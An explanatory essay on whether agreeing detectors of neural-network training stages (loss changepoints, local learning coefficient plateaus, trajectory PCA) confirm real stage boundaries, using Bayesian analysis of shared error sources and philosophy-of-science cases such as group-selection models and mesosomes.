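# Do Agreeing Detectors Show That Training Stages Are Real? Shared Inputs, Common Causes and Independent Confirmation

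## Training stages, three ways to detect them, and the argument from agreement

A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in a very large number of small steps. At each step, an algorithm gives the network a batch of examples, computes how badly its outputs fit them, and shifts the weights a little in a direction that improves the fit. The measure of misfit is called the loss. A plot of the loss against the number of steps is called the loss curve, and it usually falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Researchers who want to study the process afterwards save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

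Small corrections can add up to uneven progress. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with about three million weights to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in ordinary text. Early on, the model learned which token tends to follow which, and then it learned common longer sequences. Later it built an induction circuit, a set of attention heads (components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones) that together continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "B". Researchers call periods like these developmental stages. A stage boundary is the training step at which one stage ends and the next begins.

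Work on stages belongs to developmental interpretability, a research programme that tries to understand what a network computes by studying how its structure forms. The motivation is partly practical, since researchers who know where the stages lie can choose which checkpoints to compare and might one day predict a capability before it shows in behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence so far is almost all retrospective, in that researchers find transitions in a finished run and match them to events they already know about.

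The training algorithm itself contains no stage boundaries. Researchers infer them with a detector, which is any procedure that turns a series of checkpoints into a list of proposed boundaries.

### The detectors

The simplest detector looks for a loss changepoint, a step at which the level or slope of the loss curve changes markedly. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 14 million to 472 million weights and plotted the loss against the step number, with both axes logarithmic. Each curve looks like two straight lines joined by a bend, where the loss abruptly starts to fall more slowly. They fitted a function with a single break to each curve and used the break to locate the slowdown, at about step 5,900 for their smallest model and 4,600 for their largest.

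A loss curve averages over everything the network is learning, though, and most of what it learns is too small to change the curve's shape. Barez and colleagues call the aggregate loss the crudest tool for finding transitions, and warn that a smooth stretch is not evidence that nothing happened. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the loss by training example and by the direction in which the weights move, to reveal breakthroughs that the aggregate curve hides.

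Another detector looks for plateaus in the estimated local learning coefficient, or LLC. Near a minimum of the loss, some changes to the weights raise the loss at once, while others barely raise it or leave it unchanged. A minimum with many changes of the second kind is called degenerate. The LLC measures this degeneracy and comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. It is defined using the region of weight settings near the minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum loss by no more than a small tolerance ε. If the volume of that region shrinks in proportion to ε to the power λ as ε approaches zero (up to a logarithmic factor), then λ is the LLC.

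Two loss landscapes over two weights show how this works. In a quadratic bowl, with loss w₁² + w₂², the region within tolerance ε is a disc of area πε. Reducing the tolerance to a hundredth of its value reduces the area by the same factor, so the LLC is 1. A quartic bowl, with loss w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, has a much flatter floor. Each weight can move by about the fourth root of ε, so the area scales as the square root of ε. The same reduction in tolerance leaves a tenth of the area, so the LLC is 1/2, and this lower value means the quartic bowl is more degenerate.

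In simple cases like these, each weight contributes one half to the LLC if the loss is quadratic in it, one quarter if the loss is quartic, and nothing if the loss does not depend on it. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of weights that a solution uses, with partial credit for weights that matter only weakly. It does not measure how wide or steep the bowl is. Replacing the quadratic bowl with 0.01w₁² + 0.01w₂² makes it ten times wider but leaves the LLC at 1. Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing the LLC as the breadth of a basin for this reason.

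The reason to expect plateaus in this number to mark boundaries comes from Bayesian statistics. For a Bayesian learner with n examples, in Watanabe's theory, each candidate solution has a score of roughly n times its loss plus its LLC times log n, and the learner's belief concentrates on the solution with the lowest score. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and an LLC of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 30. The simple solution has the lower score up to about 20,000 examples. Beyond that, the complex one does, and the learner's belief shifts abruptly to it. The LLC of the favoured solution therefore stays flat at 10, jumps to 30, and stays flat again.

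Hoogland and colleagues apply this picture to ordinary training by analogy. Flat spots in the LLC curve would be moments when the network pauses near one solution before moving to the next. They acknowledge that the general connection between Bayesian jumps and stages in ordinary training is not yet understood, and this gap matters for dating the boundary between stages. Cullen and Estan-Ruiz (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, study grokking, a network's delayed switch from memorising its training examples to generalising from them. In their account, the LLC ranks the competing solutions, while the optimiser's dynamics govern how the network moves from one to the other during training. They still find that estimated LLC curves track the onset of generalisation. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026)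 extends the theory to networks that learn from rewards, and predicts that they should pass in stages from simple, poor policies to complex, good ones.

In practice, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights near a checkpoint and averaging how much higher the loss is there. Hoogland and colleagues compute one estimate per checkpoint, smooth the curve, and place a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time is zero or close enough to it. The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for "close enough", and whether the slope is taken against time or its logarithm. This last choice can matter only where the slope is near zero but not exactly zero, because the two slopes differ by a factor of t, the training time, and so are zero at the same points.

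The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. The estimates are still stable if the sampler stays close enough to the checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues leave the reason as an open problem.

The remaining detector, trajectory PCA, tracks how a model's outputs change during training. A researcher runs every checkpoint on the same inputs and writes each checkpoint's outputs as one long row of numbers. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used 512 input sequences with 16 predictions each, so each checkpoint became a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and each training run became a path through that space. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which the points vary most, and projecting the path onto them gives a curve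 that can be plotted.

The networks in that study learned to do linear regression from examples in their input. Some of them first approached ridge regression, a general method suited to any task of the kind, and later specialised to the tasks in their training data. This is visible in the curves, which bend towards the ridge solution on their way to the specialised one. The two components in the drawing account for only 27.5% of the variation across the family of networks, and Carroll and colleagues say that interpreting this kind of analysis on time series requires care.

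Finding boundaries on a curve requires a rule about which bends count. The rule discussed here dates from the first version of the paper by Hoogland and colleagues, which they circulated in February 2024. It uses the circle that fits the curve most closely at each point, which is small where the curve turns sharply. The centres of these circles trace a second curve. A cusp in that second curve marks a turning point, where the first curve stops bending more tightly and starts to straighten, or the reverse. Such a cusp can come from the projection alone, and random walks produce curves of a similar shape. Hoogland and colleagues therefore counted a turning point only if it appeared at the same step, and at the same coordinates, in every plot of one principal component against another. A turning point that passes this test is called a form.

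### The argument from agreement

In that 2024 version, plateaus in the LLC curve set the boundaries. Where a form lay near a plateau, Hoogland and colleagues treated it as further evidence that the boundary was correct. They also looked for changes in behaviour and in internal structure that fitted each stage, and in presenting the work they described these confirming metrics as independent. The version published in 2025 no longer uses the output trajectory. It compares the LLC stages with behavioural and structural metrics, and claims only "suggestive evidence" of a link between degeneracy and development. But the earlier reasoning is natural, and it applies to any set of detectors. Spelled out, it runs:

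1. If there is a real stage boundary near a given step, each detector is likely to propose a boundary there.
2. The detectors do all propose a boundary near that step.
3. The detectors are independent: if there is no real boundary near that step, a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from another more likely.
4. Without a real boundary, then, their agreement would be an improbable coincidence.
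5. So their agreement is strong evidence that the boundary is real.

This is triangulation, the inference that something is real because several methods with different weaknesses agree on it. Scientists rely on this form of argument constantly, and the form is fine, but the premises are a problem here.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to produce separate plateaus in the LLC curve. Two of the boundaries in their regression model are clearly visible in the loss, but those in their language model are not. A missing signal from one detector is therefore only weak evidence against a boundary. The argument has to rest on cases where detectors coincide, so premise 2 needs to specify how close counts as "near". On a logarithmic time axis, step 1,000 is as far from step 2,000 as step 10,000 is from step 20,000, so two marks that look adjacent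 late in training can be thousands of steps apart.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. An LLC estimate is an average of differences in loss, and the loss is a function of the network's outputs, which trajectory PCA also tracks. A sudden change in the outputs, whatever its cause, can therefore affect all three detectors. Some of the behavioural metrics are also computed from the loss. The in-context learning score, which Hoogland and colleagues use to confirm the stage in which the induction circuit is completed, is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. The detectors do differ in what they measure. At each checkpoint, the LLC estimate uses nearby weights that the training run may never have reached, and the output trajectory retains detail that the loss averages away. But a difference in formula is not enough to establish independence, and without independence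 premise 4 does not follow.

### What "real" can mean

The conclusion has an ambiguity of its own, because people who call a stage boundary real may be making claims of quite different strength.

The most modest claim is that the turning point marking the boundary belongs to the training run and is not an artefact of the sampler's random noise, the smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints or the projection onto a few components. Repeating the measurement tests part of this. Hoogland and colleagues report that repeated LLC estimates for their regression model had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. The estimate rises by 149 during the second stage and falls by 44 during the fourth, far more than noise of that size would produce. Over the fifth and last stage it changes by less than 4, which is smaller than the standard deviation.

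A stronger claim is that the network's learning changes pace or direction at the boundary. Mircea and colleagues both date and explain one such change, a slowdown. As learning slows, the corrections that would help with different tokens come to oppose one another, so improvement on some tokens is offset by deterioration on others. Their measure of this cancellation, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), climbs from 0.5 to 0.95. That alone cuts the net improvement tenfold, while the shrinking of the changes on individual tokens cuts it by a factor of only 1.5. The learning does change there, but this doesn't show that the network has acquired a new circuit. Even the date of the slowdown can depend on the run's configuration. It comes later in OLMo 7B, a larger model from another group, than in the smaller OLMo model, and Mircea and colleagues think this is probably because of a longer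 warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs).

Claims about how quickly a model changes also depend on the measure used. Barez and colleagues review a dispute over abilities that seem to emerge suddenly. The share of answers that match exactly can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. This explains some of the reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and in internal representations.

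The strongest claim is that the network's internal organisation changes at the boundary. For instance, attention heads might take on new functions, or components that used to work separately might begin to work together. This claim would make a boundary most useful for understanding the network, and the evidence for it has to come at least partly from inside the network. Hoogland and colleagues, for example, measured how strongly each head attends to the immediately preceding token. For two heads in the first layer, that score rises over the two stages in which the induction circuit forms.

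Evidence for the modest claim need not be evidence for the strongest one. A researcher could repeat an LLC estimate many times with fresh noise and establish that the curve has a plateau without learning what the attention heads were doing. A sharp change in performance also does not imply a sharp change in the network's parts. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became induction-like, and their largely additive contributions produced an abrupt improvement in the network as a whole. A detector that marked this improvement would be right about the pace of learning, but it would mislead anyone who took it for the date at which the heads reorganised, because they changed gradually.

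The mismatch can also run the other way, with the reorganisation beginning well before the boundary that opens the next stage. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained, the heads that later form the induction circuit start to read from and write to a shared part of the network's internal state during the second stage, before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns.

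Agreement between a plateau and a form supports the modest claim most directly, because it helps rule out errors peculiar to one procedure. It is evidence about internal organisation only to the extent that there is separate reason to think outputs and organisation change together. Barez and colleagues list as an open question which transitions in behaviour reflect genuine changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

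## How much agreeing detectors confirm when their errors are shared

The argument from agreement requires the detectors' false alarms to be independent. If they are, agreement among three mediocre detectors is strong evidence for a stage boundary at the step they mark, but otherwise it can be weaker evidence than a mark from one of them alone. Both results, and the kind of dependence that weakens the evidence, can be derived from elementary probability theory.

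### Likelihood ratios and when they multiply

A detector fires when it proposes a boundary near a given step. Its likelihood ratio is the probability that it fires if there is a real boundary there, divided by the probability that it fires if there is none. A detector with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence, because it fires just as often either way. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a real boundary after the detector fires are the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio.

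Suppose a detector fires with probability 0.8 at a real boundary and 0.2 elsewhere, so its likelihood ratio is 4. If the odds of a real boundary were even beforehand, one firing raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If three such detectors are independent given whether the boundary is real, all three fire with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 at a real boundary and 0.2³ = 0.008 elsewhere. The joint likelihood ratio is then 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so three firings raise even odds to 64 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

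The calculation requires two kinds of independence, because it multiplies probabilities twice. Cubing 0.8 assumes that, at real boundaries, a hit by one detector doesn't change the probability that the others will hit. Cubing 0.2 assumes the same about false alarms at steps with no boundary. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. If the hits are independent but the false alarms always coincide, the joint ratio falls from 64 to 0.512/0.2, or about 2.6. If the false alarms are independent but the hits always coincide, it rises to 0.8/0.008, or 100. Dependence therefore strengthens the evidence from agreement when it makes detectors hit together, but greatly weakens it when it makes them raise false alarms together.

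Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, use "conditional probabilistic independence" to mean these two assumptions plus the requirement that each piece of evidence supports the hypothesis on its own. They prove that two pieces of evidence meeting this condition always support the hypothesis more strongly together than either does alone. The joint ratio is the product of two ratios that both exceed 1, so it exceeds each of them. But they point out that this guarantees only that the hypothesis becomes more probable, not that anyone should now believe it. For example, two detectors that meet the condition with ratios of 1.1 each have a joint ratio of only 1.21.

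The condition is sufficient for agreement to help, though not necessary. Where it fails, two findings that each favour a hypothesis can jointly count against it. Stegenga and Menon illustrate this with a murder case. Half the suspects come from La Jolla, and 60% of those are blond, against 40% of the other suspects. The figures for type A blood are the same. A blond hair or a drop of type A blood at the scene would therefore each favour La Jolla with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, against 40% of the others, so finding both gives a ratio of one half and lowers the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 33%. The hair analysis and the blood test share no equipment or theory, so inspecting the two methods would not reveal the problem. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived, but something similar happens to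 detectors with a shared error source.

### Harmless and harmful common causes

Detectors can be independent in the relevant sense even though their marks are correlated, just as a newspaper and a radio station that both cover a baseball game will agree about the score. In the illustration, if half the candidate steps are real boundaries, each detector fires at half of all candidate steps. Once one detector has fired, the probability that a second fires at the same step rises from 0.50 to 0.68, even though the two are conditionally independent. This happens because the first mark makes it more likely that the step is a real boundary, and detectors are more likely to fire at real boundaries.

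Stegenga and Menon draw such situations as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each variable to the ones it directly influences. In their ideal network, arrows run from the hypothesis to two of its consequences, and from each consequence to one piece of evidence. The only path between the two pieces of evidence passes through the hypothesis, so they are independent once we fix whether the hypothesis is true. Applied to training, the hypothesis is that a boundary is real, its consequences might be a bend in the output trajectory and a change in degeneracy, and the evidence is the detectors' marks. A real boundary is a common cause of the marks, but a harmless one, because detectors are meant to respond to it.

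Agreement can mislead when an extra variable has arrows to both pieces of evidence. In Stegenga and Menon's second network, this variable is an assumption about the apparatus that both methods rely on. Knowing whether the hypothesis is true no longer makes the evidence independent, because a path through the assumption stays open, and the methods may agree only because the assumption is false. Microscopists came to believe in mesosomes, supposed structures inside bacteria, in roughly this way. For training detectors, the assumption might be that only a change of stage disturbs the outputs near the step in question. A scheduled drop in the learning rate could violate this assumption, which would make the drop a harmful common cause, or shared error source.

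Evidence can still be useful when it rests on a shared assumption. Stegenga and Menon note that if the assumption is so well established that its probability is practically 1, it drops out of the Bayesian network. The loss, the LLC estimate and the output trajectory all depend on the trained network's outputs. How much this weakens the evidence from their agreement depends on how often those outputs change in a misleading way.

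Whether a common cause weakens the evidence from agreeing detectors also depends on the hypothesis. Suppose attention heads reorganise gradually but the outputs change abruptly, and three detectors mark the step where the outputs change. The abrupt change is a harmless common cause if the claim is that learning changes pace at that step, but a shared source of error if the claim is that the internal organisation changes there. The same three marks have different likelihood ratios for the two claims, so a statement that two detectors are independent needs to specify the claim being tested.

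An example in *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) shows the difference between the two claims. A friend predicts a storm for tomorrow, relying on a forecast that is right 80% of the time. Because the friend is also fallible, her prediction raises the probability of a storm from 50% to only 68%. A second friend then predicts a storm too. If she heard a different forecast, the probability rises to 82%, but if she heard the same one, it rises only to 76%. In the second case, her prediction also helps confirm what the forecast was. On the example's figures, the probability that it predicted a storm reaches 94%. More friends who heard the same forecast would push that figure towards certainty, but the probability of a storm could never exceed 80%, the accuracy of the forecast.

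A similar problem arises when detectors that all rely on a network's outputs are used to study its circuits. Their agreement could establish beyond doubt that the outputs changed, but it would provide no more evidence about the circuits than that change does. The parallel is imperfect because an LLC estimate also uses some information from nearby weights that the other detectors lack.

### A shared error source and the ceiling it sets

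Take the three detectors again and keep their individual rates at 0.8 and 0.2, so that each of them, tested alone, looks exactly as it did before. Now add a shared error source. With probability 0.15 it makes all three fire, whether or not there is a real boundary. In the remaining 85% of cases they fire independently, at whatever rates keep the individual totals fixed. Those rates are 0.65/0.85, or 0.765, at a real boundary and 0.05/0.85, or 0.059, elsewhere. The probability that all three fire is then:

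- at a real boundary, 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.765³ = 0.530
- elsewhere, 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ = 0.150

The joint likelihood ratio is about 3.5, compared with 64 for three independent detectors and 4 for a single detector. Starting from even odds, the probability of a real boundary is 0.78 when the three dependent detectors agree, 0.98 when three independent detectors agree, and 0.80 when one detector fires alone. Almost all of the 0.150 probability of a joint false alarm comes from the shared source. Three separate false alarms at once contribute only 0.0002, so although agreement is good at ruling out that kind of coincidence, doing so helps very little here.

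Extra agreement can lower the probability that a boundary is real. With two of these detectors the likelihood ratio is 4.2, slightly higher than with one, but it falls to 3.5 with three, 2.9 with four and 1.4 with ten. When the shared source is inactive, each detector misses about a quarter of real boundaries, so all ten would rarely detect the same one. When the source is active, it triggers all ten. As more detectors agree, the shared source therefore becomes a more likely explanation. In the three-detector case, starting from even odds that the boundary is real, the probability that the shared source was active rises from 0.15 to 0.30 once one detector has fired, and to 0.44 once all three have.

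This decline depends on the detectors missing real boundaries independently. If their hits always coincided, the ratio for three detectors would be 0.8/0.15, or 5.3, and it would not fall as more detectors were added. A general limit keeps the ratio from going much higher, however the hits overlap.

Let s be the probability that the shared source makes every detector fire at a step with no real boundary. Unanimous agreement then has a probability of at least s at such a step, and at most 1 at a real boundary. The likelihood ratio for unanimous agreement therefore cannot exceed 1/s, however many detectors there are and however good they are. For s = 0.15 the limit is 6.7. A researcher who starts from even odds cannot reach a probability above 0.87 that a boundary is real by adding more detectors of the same kind, and one who starts out thinking that only one candidate step in ten is a real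 boundary cannot exceed 0.43.

The following table gives the ratio for three agreeing detectors as s varies, with the individual rates still at 0.8 and 0.2.

| Probability s of the shared error source | Ratio for three detectors | Ceiling 1/s | Probability of a real boundary, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | none | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 100 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 9.6 | 20 | 0.91 |
| 0.10 | 5.2 | 10 | 0.84 |
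| 0.15 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | 2.7 | 5 | 0.73 |

Most of the loss occurs at small values of s. A shared source that acts at one step in a hundred cuts the ratio by more than half, and at s = 0.13 three agreeing detectors provide about as much evidence as one. The table stops at 0.20 because a source that trips every detector adds to the false alarms of each, so s cannot exceed the lowest individual false-alarm rate. Including a detector that almost never raises a false alarm would therefore limit the loss by keeping s small, but that detector would be strong evidence on its own, so the support would come from it rather than from the agreement.

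Researchers can't tell whether detectors share an error source by counting how often they agree. Imagine two pairs of detectors, with half of all candidate steps being real boundaries. The detectors in one pair are conditionally independent and fire at 88.7% of real boundaries and 11.3% of other steps. Those in the other pair have rates of 80% and 20% and a shared error source with s = 0.15. In both pairs, each detector fires at half the steps, and the two fire together at 40% of them. Yet the independent detectors are 62 times as likely to fire together at a real boundary as at another step, while the dependent ones are only 4.2 times as likely. Pilditch and colleagues make the general point that different structures of dependence can produce the same pattern of correlated reports. To estimate s, researchers need steps where they know by other means that no boundary exists.

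### The debate over varied evidence

Philosophers of science have debated a closely related claim, the variety-of-evidence thesis. It says that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of a single kind. Whether the thesis holds depends on what happens when a source of evidence goes wrong.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, assume that an instrument has probability r of being reliable, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability a, whatever the truth. They compare two positive reports from the same instrument with one from each of two independent instruments. The independent instruments confirm more only if 1 − 2(1 − r)(1 − a) is greater than zero. If r and a are both 0.2 and the instruments test the hypothesis directly,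 two positive reports from one instrument have a likelihood ratio of 7.25, compared with only 5.1 for reports from two instruments. A randomiser that seldom gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row, so the repetition suggests that the instrument is reliable. When the instruments are dubious to begin with, this evidence of reliability adds more confirmation than independence does.

The result depends on the model's odd assumption that a defective instrument is a randomiser, with each report a fresh coin toss. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objects to this and instead treats unreliable sources as systematically biased, so that each one always reports in favour of the hypothesis or always against it. With the same numbers, one positive report has a ratio of 2.25, and a second from the same instrument adds nothing, because an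 instrument biased towards positive reports would have given it anyway. Positive reports from two independent instruments still have a combined ratio of 5.1. In Claveau's model, two fully independent sources always do better than one, so the variety-of-evidence thesis still holds. When he allowed for degrees of independence, he did find exceptions, but only for sources that were very probably unreliable.

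In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier keep the biased sources and restore a layer from Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which sources report on testable consequences of the hypothesis. A consequence can fail to occur when the hypothesis is true or occur when it is false. Evidence can then vary because the sources have separate reasons for being unreliable or because they test different consequences. Separate reasons always strengthen confirmation when fully separate reliability is compared with fully shared reliability, but testing different consequences does not always do so.

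In one of their examples, a source is reliable with probability 0.75 and, if unreliable, is stuck on positive with probability 0.33. Each consequence of the hypothesis occurs with probability 0.33 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false. A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second positive report from the same source about the same consequence leaves it at 0.79. If the second report is instead about a different consequence, the probability falls to 0.67, because a stuck source is then a more likely explanation than two rare consequences both occurring. The probability that the source is stuck on positive rises from 0.08 to 0.39 after the first report, and to 0.67 after the report about a different consequence.

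This is the mechanism that dragged down the three detectors. Write p and q for the probability of a consequence when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, and s for the probability that the shared source is stuck on positive. Two positive reports about different consequences then have a likelihood ratio of

(p²r + s) / (q²r + s).

With cubes in place of squares, and r = 0.85, s = 0.15, p = 0.765 and q = 0.059, the formula gives the 3.5 in the illustration. The result also cannot exceed the ceiling, because the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least s.

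Claveau and Grenier show that testing a second consequence of a hypothesis is worse than testing the first one again when rpq + s(p + q − 1) is negative. This requires p + q to be less than 1, which means that the consequence is less likely to occur when the hypothesis is true than to be absent when it is false. A cautious boundary detector is like this because strict rules about what counts as a turning point produce few false alarms but many misses. Strict rules don't help when a shared source of error also satisfies them, and the extra misses make unanimous detections more suspicious.

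With shared reliability, testing a second consequence is worse in 28% of the parameter combinations that Claveau and Grenier consider. They warn in a similar case that such a share is not a probability, since there is no reason to assume that all combinations are equally likely in practice. They conclude that the thesis is a rule of thumb with many exceptions.

Some of those exceptions may come from the way Claveau measured partial independence. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, shows that this measure can produce negative probabilities. For example, two sources might each be reliable with probability 0.025 and, if unreliable, be stuck on positive with probability 0.9. At one intermediate degree of independence, the measure gives a probability of about −0.03% that one is reliable while the other is stuck on positive. Landes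 replaces it with a simpler measure, under which two sources in effect share their status with some probability and are otherwise independent. With this measure, partial independence creates no new exceptions in the models of Claveau or of Bovens and Hartmann.

Landes does not claim to have vindicated the thesis, and the exceptions that matter most for detectors still stand. Claveau and Grenier's example compares one consequence with two while reliability is fully shared, so it does not use the faulty measure. The simpler measure is useful here because it shows how partial sharing affects the ceiling. Suppose each detector has a 0.15 probability of being stuck on positive at a given step, and there is a 0.5 probability that all of them share their status. They are then all stuck together with a probability of at least 0.075, so the ceiling rises from 6.7 to about 13, and adding detectors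 cannot raise it further.

The last model in this debate, from Osimani and Landes's *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2021), drops the assumption that sources are either perfect or useless. Reliable instruments can make random errors, and biased ones lean towards positive reports without always giving them. Osimani and Landes rightly object that in Bovens and Hartmann's model, a long series of agreeing reports from one instrument never looks too good to be true. With r and a at 0.2 in that model, five positive reports in a row from the same instrument have a likelihood ratio of about 780.

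The thesis can fail in their model too, but only when biased sources do not have a higher error ratio (false-positive rate divided by true-positive rate) than reliable ones. When they do, two independent sources confirm a hypothesis more strongly than one source used twice. This condition holds if biased instruments are badly biased, as Osimani and Landes think they usually are in practice. In a later summary, *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, they conclude that the value of agreeing evidence depends on assumptions about how the evidence arises.

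### Which model of error suits training detectors

The sampler behind an LLC estimate is the closest thing to a randomiser among training detectors, because running it again on the same checkpoint produces a new error unrelated to the last. This noise is unlikely to affect the output trajectory at the same step, so agreement between detectors quickly rules it out as the explanation. To that extent, Bovens and Hartmann's model is accurate and its implications are encouraging.

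But a shared error source produces the same error on every run. If a drop in the learning rate bends the loss curve and the output trajectory at step 5,000, rerunning the detectors on the same checkpoints will produce the same marks at step 5,000. Repetition can't reveal the error, just as it can't with Claveau's stuck instruments, so his model better describes the errors that threaten the argument from agreement.

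The stuck-instrument model needs two changes to fit detectors. First, it should treat each step as reliable or unreliable, rather than each detector, because a stuck instrument stays stuck, while a detector that errs at one step may be silent for the next ten thousand. At any step, either something disturbs the run or nothing does, and all the detectors share that condition. Second, the model should let detectors respond less regularly than stuck instruments do. Detectors miss real boundaries, as the loss curve did in the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, and a disturbance need not trigger all of them. It could push the outputs for some inputs one way and for others the opposite way, bending the trajectory but leaving the average loss unchanged.

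Osimani and Landes's model of error suits training detectors best, and it allows for both kinds of irregularity. It has to be used within the structure that Claveau and Grenier studied, where sources that look at different consequences share their reliability. This is a judgement about how the detectors work, and it does not supply their error rates, which greatly affect how much their agreement confirms.

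Suppose, in the three-detector illustration, that the disturbance still occurs with probability s = 0.15 but now trips each detector separately with probability c. The individual rates stay at 0.8 and 0.2. With c = 1 the ratio is 3.5, as before. With c = 0.8 it is 6.6, and with c = 0.5 it is 25. The ceiling for three detectors is now 1/(sc³) instead of 1/s, and when c is below 1 it rises as detectors are added. Differences between detectors can therefore restore much of the value of their agreement, if those differences make the detectors respond differently to the same disturbance.

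That calculation assumes that the detectors respond to each disturbance separately. But large disturbances may trip all three detectors and small ones none. If half of the disturbances are large, each detector still responds to half of them, but the source now behaves like one with s = 0.075 that always trips all three, and the ratio is 6.7 instead of 25. Which case applies depends on whether a disturbance to the outputs large enough to register in one detector must also register in the others.

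## What independence between methods means, and cases where agreement misled scientists

To judge whether a given set of detectors will err separately or together, researchers need to know how the methods work and how they go wrong. They can't work it out from probability theory alone, and philosophers of science disagree about what to look for.

### Robust results and illusory ones

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of measuring, detecting or deriving it. He adds that researchers should also find out how far this sameness extends and explain the cases where it fails.

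Wimsatt argues for valuing robustness by comparing two ways of arranging fallible steps. In a chain of reasoning, every step has to be right, so a chain of twenty steps, each with a 5% chance of error, holds only 36% of the time. When several methods lead separately to the same result, the result loses its support only if they all fail, which is unlikely if their failures are independent. Wimsatt calls it illusory robustness when researchers wrongly assume that the failures are independent.

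His example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour some groups, as well as some individuals, over others. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of the process, and almost all implied that it would rarely matter. Most of their simplifying assumptions differed, so the conclusion looked robust. But when Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory, group selection outweighed individual selection acting in the opposite direction under a wide range of conditions.

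This led him to re-examine the models, and he found five widely shared assumptions. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. The assumptions were all biologically unrealistic, and each separately weakened group selection. One was that groups could differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced, although differences in reproduction have a much greater effect on selection.

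The modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so wanting the same result doesn't explain their shared mistakes. Wimsatt blames a habit of thinking of a group as merely a collection of individuals. Counting the differences between the models would not have exposed the problem, because the models differed in many assumptions but not enough in the ones that determined the result.

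### Different physics, same specimen

One remedy is to choose methods that have as little as possible in common. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking describes small dots, called dense bodies, that electron microscopes reveal in blood platelets. The dots might have been artefacts of the instrument. Microscopists fixed slices of platelets to a tiny metal grid with lettered squares, photographed them with an electron microscope, then prepared them for a fluorescence microscope and photographed them again. They used the letters to find the same piece of cell in both pictures, and the dots were in the same places. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but he knew within five minutes of examining the pictures that he was wrong.

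Hacking calls electron transmission and fluorescence "essentially unrelated chunks of physics", and thinks it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false pattern. In a passage that Stegenga and Menon quote, the philosopher Sylvia Culp similarly asks that techniques not all rely on the same theoretical assumptions to interpret their raw data. Stegenga and Menon call this general idea ontic independence. They object that it ignores the hypothesis being tested, since a light microscope and an electron microscope count as independent in this sense whatever they are used to test.

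Hacking regards agreement between microscopes as an excellent but not conclusive reason to believe in a structure, and as only one of several reasons microscopists have. His argument also covers only artefacts of the imaging process. If the specimen was damaged before imaging, two microscopes with unrelated physics will both show the damage.

### Mesosomes

In the 1950s, electron microscopists began to see bag-shaped membranes inside bacteria. The bacteriologist Fitz-James named them mesosomes in 1960 and suggested that many bacteria had them. According to Stegenga and Menon, he had preserved his bacteria with several fixation techniques, chemical treatments that hold a cell's structure in place for viewing. He had seen mesosomes with both electron and light microscopes, and claimed to have seen them in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists later purified mesosomes from several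 species and ran many tests to determine their function. Scientists proposed that mesosomes helped cells divide, build cell walls and copy DNA.

Around 1967, Nanne Nanninga began to examine the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* by freeze-fracture, which involves freezing cells and breaking them open. He recalls in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* that he found no mesosomes in these cells unless he had first fixed them with osmium tetroxide, a standard chemical fixative. The species and the technique were the same, which suggested that the fixative caused the difference. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir from the same Amsterdam laboratory, also reports that unfixed cells showed no mesosomes.

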